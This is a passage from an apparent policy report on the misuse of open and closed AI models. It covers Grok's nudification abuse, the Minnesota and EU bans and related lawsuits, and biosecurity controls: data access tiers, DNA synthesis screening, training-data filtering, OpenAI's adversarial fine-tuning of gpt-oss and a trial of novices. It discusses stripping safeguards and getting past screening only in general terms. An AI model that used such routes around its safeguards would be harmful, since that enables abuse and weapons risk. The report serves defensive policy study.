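Regulators in many countries, including Ireland, India, Brazil and Australia, also opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. These blocks and the bad publicity probably hurried the company more than the prospect of a penalty did. Ofcom said, in answer to a Freedom of Information request, that it had not issued X or xAI a notice of contravention over such images. In February Ofcom (2026) also explained the limits of its powers over AI chatbots. British law lets it examine a platform's systems for protecting users, but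 not order the removal of individual posts, according to *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes*.

The January fix was incomplete. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reported in September that xAI had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota after a state law took effect there. So xAI had presumably left some version available elsewhere, though the law may define nudification more broadly than the abuse that X acted against in January. The change also showed how precisely the owner of a closed model can control it, since xAI altered the service for about 2% of Americans and left it unchanged for everyone else.

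A closed service also keeps records that can help the police. *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (Masnick, 2026) mentions arrests of people who had used Grok to make CSAM. Some of those arrests followed reports from X. But a company has to act on its records. In a lawsuit against xAI, a woman in Wyoming alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photograph of her as a child. According to her complaint, xAI sent only one report to NCMEC, attached none of the images, and did not give investigators his IP address despite repeated requests. xAI didn't respond to questions about the case. If the complaint is right, the company failed to act on thousands of abusive images and videos recorded in its own logs.

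### Suing the developer of an open model

In July 2026 the plaintiffs in that lawsuit added Stability AI as a defendant. Three teenagers in Tennessee say an app on a perpetrator's phone used the company's image technology to make CSAM of them. They accuse Stability AI of negligence and defective product design, among other things. Unlike xAI, Stability AI could not see what the perpetrator was doing, so the case against it concerns how it built and released its models.

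As part of the plaintiffs' case, their lawyer argues that Stability AI knew from Stable Diffusion 2 how to restrict sexual images, then relaxed the restrictions because users didn't like them. Stability AI calls any suggestion that safety is not a top priority "categorically wrong" and says it has robust safeguards.

The history of Stable Diffusion 2 supports the claim that Stability AI had a choice. It is weaker evidence that a different choice would have protected these teenagers, since users could keep using version 1. The company may also argue that the app's maker, who chose the model and decided whether to filter its output, was the last business able to prevent the abuse. A ruling against Stability AI could still change what developers do before they release a model.

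### Minnesota's ban and free expression

In May 2026, Minnesota's legislature passed a law, by 197 votes to 1, directly banning websites and apps that offer nudification. Fortune (2026) describes it as the first state law of its kind. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law was due to take effect, and warned of penalties of up to $500,000 per violation.

xAI accepted that Minnesota probably had a compelling interest in stopping people from making and distributing nudes of others without consent. Its objection, which MPR News (2026) quotes, was that the law punishes AI companies for helping to create "a substantial amount of protected speech" in pursuit of that goal. The complaint included satirical pictures of President Trump and of Musk in scant clothing. xAI also argued that the law covers some images made with consent and holds a company responsible for what users make even if it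 has safeguards.

xAI has an obvious interest in winning, but others share its concern. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns both nudification apps and Grok, yet considers the Minnesota law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of intimate-image abuse, has made a similar complaint about the Take It Down Act. It calls that Act vague and overbroad, and says it lacks adequate safeguards against misuse. Someone could, for example, demand the removal of a lawful picture, and a platform with 48 hours to decide might simply comply.

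A federal judge refused to suspend the Minnesota law on 4 September. He criticised xAI for waiting almost three months to sue, which suggested that the company did not fear immediate harm, but he did not decide whether the law was constitutional. On 2 October, after the law had been in force for two months, an appeals court temporarily blocked it, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports.

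The objection is strongest for general image editors, which people use for satire, art and many other purposes. It is weaker for a website designed to turn uploaded photographs of people into fake nudes. A law that treated the two differently and gave general tools credit for good safeguards would, in theory, be easier to defend.

### What the EU ban prohibits

The EU's ban makes the same distinction. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and it took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate CSAM, and systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent.

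A company may not put such a system on the EU market in either of two situations:

- The system is intended to make the prohibited material.
- The prohibited material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that does not require "significant technical modification", and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Nudification services mostly fall under the first rule. Grok and the face-swapping apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested would fall under the second, which applies even to apps advertised for innocent uses. A single bad image does not prove a violation by a general tool, because the outcome must be reproducible and the safeguards inadequate.

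The regulation mentions training-data filtering, refusal training, filters on requests and results, and abuse-detection systems as possible safeguards. A company's measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must also account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them. A service designed to make intimate images needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

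The limits on the EU ban address several of xAI's complaints about Minnesota. The ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, images made with consent, or pictures that do not reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity. The satirical pictures of Trump in scant clothing would therefore probably be legal, as would many of the Grok pictures of women in bikinis, although the Grok scandal drew most attention to the problem. Realistic nude satire of a politician would still be prohibited, whatever its message.

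The ban on using a system applies only to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph therefore falls under national criminal law, if any applies, rather than the ban.

AlgorithmWatch (2026), a nonprofit that studies automated decisions, had asked legislators to limit liability to systems without adequate safeguards and to avoid overregulating open-source AI. According to Köver, someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result, which counts as a new system. Under the regulation, the corrections a developer must make after learning of misuse also depend on how the model was released.

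The developer's liability then depends on what counts as a significant modification. Switching off a separate image filter, as users of the first Stable Diffusion could, takes almost no skill, so a developer who relied on such a filter might be liable. Fine-tuning a model on thousands of sexual images seems significant. Adding an adapter that someone else has trained, a very common way to modify these models, is somewhere in between. The AI Act also treats a model as a component and not as a complete AI system, so a company that publishes only weights may argue that the ban does not apply to it. Regulators and courts will have to settle both points.

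The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). That is a serious threat to a company like xAI, but it may mean little to an anonymous operator with no assets in Europe. Indicator estimated that the whole nudification business was worth about €35 million.

National authorities enforce most of the ban. Germany's is the Federal Network Agency, which has received more than 40 new staff positions for all its work under the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office handles systems built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X. When a national authority asks it to act, the office has up to four months to say whether it will, which is longer than the entire wave lasted during the Grok episode.

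### The test of 2 December 2026

On the morning the ban took effect, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most visited nudification websites were still reachable from Germany and Italy. Indicator tested ten sites with a photorealistic AI-generated image to avoid using a real person's picture. None rejected the image because of its content. Eight started undressing it without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free.

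The sites' main precaution was to ask users to confirm, with a checkbox or in reply to a warning, that they had consent. The person in the test image did not exist and could not have consented, so a service that verified consent should have refused the image. However, the ban covers only identifiable real people, so Indicator's test did not show the sites making an illegal image. A site might conceivably recognise a synthetic face and treat it differently, though nothing suggests that these did. Mantzarlis argues that regulators need either full access to how the services process photographs or legal protection for tests with real pictures donated by volunteers.

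At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. If the labels are accurate, these businesses could download a capable image editor instead of training one. Alibaba can't cut them off, but the sites still relied on Cloudflare and Google, which can stop serving them at any time.

A test on the first morning measures how many services complied voluntarily, but it shows little about enforcement, which had barely had time to begin. Authorities have to identify the operators, gather evidence and give them a chance to respond before imposing a fine. The American government took 13 months after the Take It Down Act became law to make its first seizure of a website. Still, the nudification services had had notice since July, when the EU published the ban, and most evidently expected nothing to happen on 2 December.

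Traffic over the following year will be a better test of whether enforcement works. The sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026, about one in six of their visits worldwide. If enforcement works, that share should fall even if the business keeps growing elsewhere. Some of the fall could come from EU visitors hiding their location with a virtual private network rather than from fewer visits.

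## AI models for biology and new access controls, 2023 to 2026

Most legislators acted against sexual deepfakes only after the abuse had become common. In biology, researchers and governments have been trying since 2023 to set up controls before harm occurs, and nobody is publicly known to have caused an outbreak with the help of AI.

Two kinds of AI model raise biosecurity concerns. A general language model, such as those behind chatbots, could guide a novice by explaining papers, planning laboratory work and suggesting why an experiment failed. A biological model learns from DNA, proteins or laboratory measurements, and predicts or designs biological molecules. Using one well takes scientific training, so the main concern is that it could help an expert make a pathogen more dangerous than any found in nature. A company can leave hazardous biology out of a language model without inconveniencing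 many customers, but the developers of a biological model have to decide which parts of biology they can leave out and still have a useful model.

### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California and its partners published in February 2025, treats DNA as text written in four letters. It learns to predict each letter from the ones before it, much as the voice model VALL-E does with codes for sound. The probability of a whole sequence, P, is the product of the probabilities the model gives to its N letters. Researchers measure the quality of these predictions by perplexity, which is P^(−1/N). Perplexity is 1 for a perfect model and 4 for one that gives all four letters equal probability. The same probabilities can help doctors judge mutations. Evolution tends to remove versions of a gene that don't work, so if the model gives a mutated human gene a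 much lower probability than the usual version, the mutation may well cause disease. This works only if the training data included enough related sequences.

ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, does similar work with proteins. The developers of both models left out viral data, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the effects. ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus-related tests without viral proteins in its training data. Evo 2's developers removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The model then did poorly at predicting how well variants of human viruses would function.

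Evo 2's developers kept viruses that infect bacteria, which can't infect people, in its training data. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers used the Evo family of models to design working viruses of that kind. Leaving out one group of viruses evidently did not make the models useless for research on other viruses.

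Further training on the missing data can restore some of the lost ability. Anyone can download Evo 2, so its developers cannot control such training, just as Stability AI could not control further training of Stable Diffusion 2.0. How long the exclusion works therefore depends on how hard the missing data are to obtain. Public databases hold many viral genomes, but measurements of how a particular change affects a virus are much scarcer because they require laboratory work.

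### Five levels of pathogen data

In 2025, at a meeting held 50 years after the Asilomar conference, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data to prevent the use of AI for bioweapons and other harm. To decide which data to control, Bloomfield and colleagues propose Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort data by what an AI model could learn from them.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
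|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open to anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics among animals | Users with accredited identities |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility and virulence, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, in a secure computing environment |
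| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the known natural strains | Screening in advance, in a secure computing environment |

The data at higher levels are more sensitive because they concern viruses closer to causing a human pandemic and, above level 1, include functional data, which link a virus's genes or proteins to what the virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model can't predict from the genome alone how easily a virus spreads or how ill it makes people, because cells and bodies are too complicated. If they are right, a developer who wants a model with those abilities needs functional data. Producing such data takes money, equipment and expertise, whereas code and computing power are increasingly easy to get.

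The proposal covers only new data. A published dataset is as hard to recall as a published model, so restricting old data would burden honest researchers and barely affect anyone who already had a copy. A scientist who is about to collect data can still decide where to store them.

The assumption about functional data could be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several existing models use sequences alone to predict how well viruses function. If models trained on enough public sequences learn to infer function, the upper levels will protect less than hoped, because the important data will already be public. Bloomfield and colleagues call for testing this by training otherwise identical models with and without particular datasets, and they describe their current levels as preliminary.

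For levels 3 and 4, Bloomfield and colleagues propose "trusted research environments", computer systems where approved scientists run their programs on the data without taking copies away. Staff check the results before releasing them. If a scientist trains a model on the most hazardous data, the model's weights also stay inside the system. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY, which covers patient records in England. Giving scientists access without copies avoids the secrecy problem that the World Health Organization's experts could not solve in the H5N1 debate. But nobody has shown that the existing systems can handle large AI training runs, and the computing would be expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply.

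They also want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board. The board would write rules specific enough for a scientist to apply before an experiment, for example by naming virus families and amounts of data. Local committees would check the scientist's classification by a fixed deadline, and the scientist could appeal. The rules would also bind privately funded researchers, unlike the American policies that did not cover the privately funded horsepox project. Bloomfield and colleagues object to leaving oversight with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), as many earlier policies did, because the agency pays for much of the research it would judge.

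### Would data controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?

Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and vaccine makers began work from it within days. Critics of data controls can reasonably argue that requiring permission first might have delayed that work. In a fast-growing epidemic, even a few weeks' delay could lead to many deaths.

Bloomfield and colleagues answer that policymakers should lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak, because sharing data immediately does so much good during one. Their scheme would already put the genome alone in level 1, where users face only light checks. The exemption would matter more for measurements of how new variants escape immunity, which would otherwise fall under level 3 or 4.

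This answers most of the objection but leaves two difficulties. Somebody has to declare the outbreak significant, and in early January 2020 officials knew of only a few dozen cases. Vaccine designers also relied on years of earlier research on related coronaviruses, done when no outbreak was large enough to have triggered an exemption. Established vaccine laboratories would presumably have qualified for access to such data, but perhaps not quickly. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues insist on deadlines.

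Light access checks, at least, seem compatible with a fast response to an outbreak. GISAID, a database set up for flu genomes, requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms, yet it became the main collection of coronavirus genomes during the pandemic.

### Deciding who may use a biological model

Controls on data do not affect models that already exist. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes rules for these models. Carter and Butchello wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that also works on biological threats. The framework sorts tools into four levels of risk and treats downloading a complete model differently from using it through a hosted service.

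| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted service with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

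Above level 1, the check for a hosted service is one step lighter because the host can go on supervising its users.

A tool's level depends mainly on whether somebody could misuse what it does. The level can rise if the tool is trained on new experimental data, can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or can generalise across many organisms. A model that predicts whether proteins will stick to each other would be level 1. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory results would be level 4. Carter and Butchello expect few tools to reach the top two levels.

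At level 2, the developer checks the user's email address or phone number and looks for a connection to a relevant institution or group. Level 3 adds a video call or an identity document, plus some evidence that the user belongs to the scientific community. At level 4, the developer also examines the project's funding documents and may contact a colleague who knows about it. Companies that make DNA to order already use similar checks on their customers.

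Carter and Butchello's example of a level 2 tool is a general model of protein or genome sequences that has not been experimentally validated. Evo 2 resembles that example, though the lack of viral data in its training arguably makes it safer. If it belongs at level 2, its developers should, under the framework, have asked who was downloading it. But the framework is voluntary, and developers can publish a tool before anyone agrees on its level.

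Checks like these can also exclude legitimate scientists, since someone at a new or poor institution may have few publications and no official email address. Several experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed asked for flexible criteria for this reason, and one wanted a person rather than a program to make the decision. Hosted services could help scientists at these institutions, who often lack the computers and specialist staff to run a large model themselves.

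Some developers already give different users different levels of access. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, through a hosted service, but gives the weights only to users with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation. When Microsoft researchers studied how AI-designed sequences might get past DNA companies' checks, they judged some of the resulting data and tools too risky to publish openly. *Science* published the study, and Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva-based body, now offer the withheld data and tools under tiered access. Nobody managed to set up a similar arrangement for the H5N1 papers in 2012.

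Managed access to a model also depends on who can get its training data. Carter and Butchello point out that a competent user with the code, the training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent model. Withholding the weights of a model trained on public data therefore offers protection mainly while training is expensive. The protection lasts longer if the data are also private, as they would be under the upper Biosecurity Data Levels.

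### Checking orders for DNA

A biological design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it. Most laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, which can refuse an order. In synthesis screening, software compares the ordered sequence with databases of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and the company checks who the customer is. If the software finds a match, staff ask whether the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA.

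Companies that sell synthetic DNA began screening orders in the late 2000s, after a few embarrassing episodes. In 2006, a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer. For years afterwards, screening was voluntary almost everywhere. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that most big suppliers were screening by 2024, while smaller ones were inconsistent. Screening costs money and annoys some customers, so a company that skips it can charge less and deliver faster.

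Zakaria and colleagues cite an IBBIS count in which only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide had publicly identifiable screening. But other suppliers may screen without advertising it, and the count weights tiny firms and market leaders equally. A screening policy may also fail. In a test Zakaria and colleagues describe, most of the suppliers approached, including members of the industry's own screening consortium, filled an invented customer's orders when they should have stopped them.

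### The American policy of November 2026

The first binding American rules applied to buyers. In 2024 the White House published a framework that would have required scientists with federal money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened orders. Screening would have covered sequences of at least 200 bases, the letters of DNA, and then of at least 50 from October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision within 90 days. The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

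Once the new policy applies in full, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from approved suppliers. The government will phase the policy in over 340 days, ending in October 2027, a year after the old framework would have reached the 50-base limit. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, suppliers must send every order of 50 bases or more to a verified screener, confirm who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers.

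The new policy's main advance is verification. Suppliers largely vouched for themselves under the 2024 framework, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now set standards for screening software and test both the software and the suppliers by trying to get past them. The policy also requires new benchtop machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that penalties include immediate loss of funding and up to five years without federal grants, and that one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. A university with hundreds of millions of dollars in grants therefore has a strong reason to control what its laboratories buy.

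*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, includes reactions from three American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he worries that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time without assured funding.

Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomes the policy and expects it to make misuse harder. But he finds some key terms vague and thinks the length limit leaves a gap. He points out that the rules apply only to federally funded researchers, and he hopes suppliers will screen every customer anyway. Screening everyone would hinder skilled people acting alone, who are unlikely to have federal funding. Esvelt also expects the policy to create much more work for biosafety officers at research institutions.

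Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that the policy applies only in the United States and focuses on synthetic DNA when there are other ways to alter an organism. It also doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in laboratories. The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but doesn't require it. She considers screening necessary and also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural pandemic too.

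Covering only federal grantees is probably the most serious of these weaknesses, and the easiest to fix by law. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers that serve customers with and without federal funding may find it simpler to screen everyone, but a supplier whose customers all lack federal funding has little reason to pay for screening.

### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

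Two bipartisan bills would extend screening to private customers. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, it would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen, backed by audits and adversarial tests. The House bill is H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in 2027. Mehta and Hopkins are less hopeful about the timing because Congress has recently passed very few laws.

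Unusually, the companies that would have to comply mostly want the law. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter from June signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Suppliers that already screen have a commercial motive, because a law would impose the same costs on their cheaper competitors. Mehta and Hopkins warn that strict rules could also entrench big firms, and recommend public standards and independent screening services that small firms can use. The AI companies would benefit too, because checks by DNA suppliers would make preventing misuse depend somewhat less on the AI companies' own safeguards.

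An American law would have effects abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States accounts for 30% to 40% of worldwide purchases of synthetic DNA, and that a rule for suppliers selling there could reduce the risk from about half of all orders. The second estimate assumes that foreign suppliers would screen all their customers, not just American ones.

The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, published in October 2024, addresses everyone who buys or sells synthetic DNA in the country, but following it is voluntary. In August 2026 ministers were considering legislation, according to unnamed people quoted in The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory for all suppliers in the EU. Member states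 would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027. New Zealand has a similar bill, which has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national rule, though some of its largest suppliers belong to the industry consortium.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set two targets for 2030 on behalf of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio: more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Given the IBBIS count, the 80% target looks very ambitious without laws in several large markets. They also want to keep would-be attackers from learning which suppliers are lax. That aim is hard to reconcile with the American list of approved suppliers, which honest buyers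 need but which also lets attackers see who is missing.

### Keeping hazardous biology out of open language models

Synthesis screening works the same way whether a customer got advice from a textbook or a chatbot, but a language model might help someone get as far as placing an order. During 2025 several companies released closed models with extra safeguards because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Those safeguards are mostly refusals and monitoring, which would stop working if the weights were published, so developers of open models have turned to filtering the training data.

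O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) carried out the most direct test of filtering training data in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on data that included text on hazardous biology and some on data with that text removed. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also resisted relearning the removed material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of text about biological threats. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example by a search tool, because filtering leaves a model's general ability to read and reason intact.

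Two other studies suggest that filtering can work in ordinary development. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. This cut the model's score above chance on a test of harmful knowledge by a third, without hurting its useful abilities. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, and their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute.

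These results look better than anything filtering achieved for sexual images, probably because laboratory biology involves many connected facts, which take far more material and computing to restore. But all three studies measured knowledge through text, and none tested whether a person with a filtered model would do worse in a laboratory.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous somebody else could make the models (Wallace et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models on tests related to those risks.

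The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" level of biological risk. Compared with other open models, it might have increased biological capability slightly but did not advance the frontier by much. These results contributed to the decision to publish. OpenAI had tested a fine-tuned version of its model before release, which the makers of the open video models apparently had not done.

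The test has limits that better work in 2025 could not have removed. OpenAI's staff could use only the methods known at the time, while people who have the weights can keep trying new ones for years. The comparison with other open models also uses a baseline that can rise with each release.

Open models have also improved. If the Singapore Consensus's gap of 3 to 12 months still holds in December 2026, the best open models match closed ones from between December 2025 and September 2026. They have probably passed o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and used as its yardstick. They may be further behind in biology than in other areas, especially where developers have filtered the data, but OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss provides little evidence about them.

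### The novice trial

Test scores can't show whether a chatbot helps an untrained person do real laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by randomly dividing 153 novices into two groups and giving both the same laboratory tasks. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models of mid-2025.

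Language models did not significantly change how many people completed the core tasks. Four of the 77 people with the models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This fits the history of biological terrorism, in which groups such as Aum Shinrikyo failed more from lack of practical skill than from lack of information.

Only nine people finished, though, so this comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The success rates for the separate tasks are more informative. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimate that a novice with a language model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval is 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a large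 advantage.

The trial is evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 could not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within weeks. It did not include trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might gain more from a model's advice. It also does not show what novices could do with the open models of December 2026, the best of which are probably more capable than any model in the trial.

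## Which lessons from image and voice models apply to more dangerous capabilities

Most of the evidence on limiting the misuse of open models comes from image and voice models, because people have misused them often enough for researchers to study the problem. No comparable cases are publicly known in biology, but leading developers and government AI institutes treat AI-assisted terrorism as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026). Stephen Casper and Max Kamachee, who led the study of video deepfakes, also co-wrote the pre-mortem, which again examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to harm. The supply chains are similar enough for the same approach, but a safeguard that works well against image abuse may do little against a biological attack, and vice versa.

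### Six points of comparison

| | Fake images and cloned voices | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Capable producers | Dozens of developers, thousands of people who modify models | Fewer developers of leading language models, but open models are only months behind |
| Physical materials | A computer | DNA or organisms, equipment, a laboratory |
| Skill left after the model has helped | Almost none once somebody shares a finished tool | A lot of practical laboratory skill |
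| Pattern of harm | Many separate incidents | Anything from a small incident to one catastrophe |
| Speed of defences | Slow, because people must change habits and laws | Slow for new vaccines and for screening rules |
| Visibility of misuse | Partial: abusers publish some of it | Low during preparation, high once people fall ill |

Language models most resemble image and voice models in that several companies can produce them. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's products (*Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026)). A single company that withholds a language model can therefore expect to delay the spread of similar models by months, much as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2.

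Biological misuse is easier to control than image misuse in two respects. An image model produces the abusive picture itself, whereas a language model can only give advice about laboratory work. Someone who follows the advice still has to obtain materials and make the experiments work, and most novices in the 2026 trial failed with or without a model. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that access to information might not be a major barrier to a biological attack, and that stronger interventions might be available at later steps toward an attack. Publishing the weights of image generators ended most control over them because misusers needed little else, but checks on DNA orders, for example, still work after somebody publishes a model's weights.

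Misuse of image models is easier to see than misuse of models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers, journalists and legislators could respond to sexual deepfakes, however slowly, because abusers posted them and shared their tools. A group preparing a pathogen would want to hide, and outsiders may never learn of a failed attempt. Özcan and colleagues warn that people may realise a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after it has been released and misused. Governments wrote their laws on nudification after years of visible abuse, and they can't count on having similar time to learn in biology.

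### Many incidents or one catastrophe

The numbers in this part and the next are invented, except where a source is named.

Suppose 1,000 people would each make 20 abusive images a year, or 20,000 in total. A measure that deters 90% of them leaves 100 people and 2,000 images, so it removes 90% of the harm. This assumes that the people who stop are typical. If the remaining 100 had made half of all the images, the measure would remove only half the harm, but in both cases each person deterred means fewer victims.

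Now suppose that 1,000 people try each year to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a 0.1% chance of success. If n is the number of people and p is each person's chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| People trying each year | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
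| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1% | 10% |

Deterring 90% of the people trying cuts the expected number of successes by 90%, as it did for images. But if one success could kill millions, a 10% chance every year is still intolerable, and it grows to 63% over a decade. If 10,000 people were trying at the start, deterring 90% of them would still leave a catastrophe more likely than not within a year.

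Friction does delay a catastrophe in this model. The chance of one reaches 50% after about eight months if 1,000 people are trying, and after about seven years if 100 are. Seven years could be enough to develop vaccines, make DNA screening compulsory and improve the detection of outbreaks. The delay before the first open image model as good as DALL-E 2 was much shorter, and hardly anyone seems to have used it to prepare.

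Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, put real data into a model like this one. He used counts of scientific publications to estimate how many people have the relevant skills, and calculated that human civilisation would typically survive for decades to centuries. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses data on the roughly 180,000 people who each wrote at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilisation, the median survival time would be 3.8 years. With 2,755 people or organisations, it would be 251 years.

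The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption, and the 3.8-year result looks too pessimistic. If the same rate had applied from the start of 2016, the chance of reaching the end of 2026 without such a plague would have been about 14% (e^(−0.18 × 11)). Perhaps far fewer than 180,000 people could make one, or almost none of them would want to. The calculations are more useful for showing how much the risk depends on the number of people able to make one, which capable open models might increase.

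The formula also treats each attempt as independent, but attackers can share methods and tools. If one skilled team strips the safeguards from a language model and publishes the result, every attacker's chance of success may rise at once. A control that all attackers have to get past lowers their chances together.

### When the most capable attackers remain

The 1,000 people in the example all had the same chance of success. If instead 900 were novices with a 0.01% chance each and 100 were experts with a 0.91% chance each, the average would still be 0.1%.

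| Measure | People still trying | Chance of at least one success in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 63% |
| Deter all 900 novices | 100 | 60% |
| Cut each expert's chance of success by 90% | 1,000 | 17% |

Suppose novices make up 90% of the people who try to misuse a capability, but experts account for almost all of the risk. Deterring every novice would then hardly reduce the risk. Making the experts fail more often would reduce it far more, even if nobody were deterred. Refusals, content filters and removals from model-sharing sites mostly stop people with little skill, so they would help little in this example.

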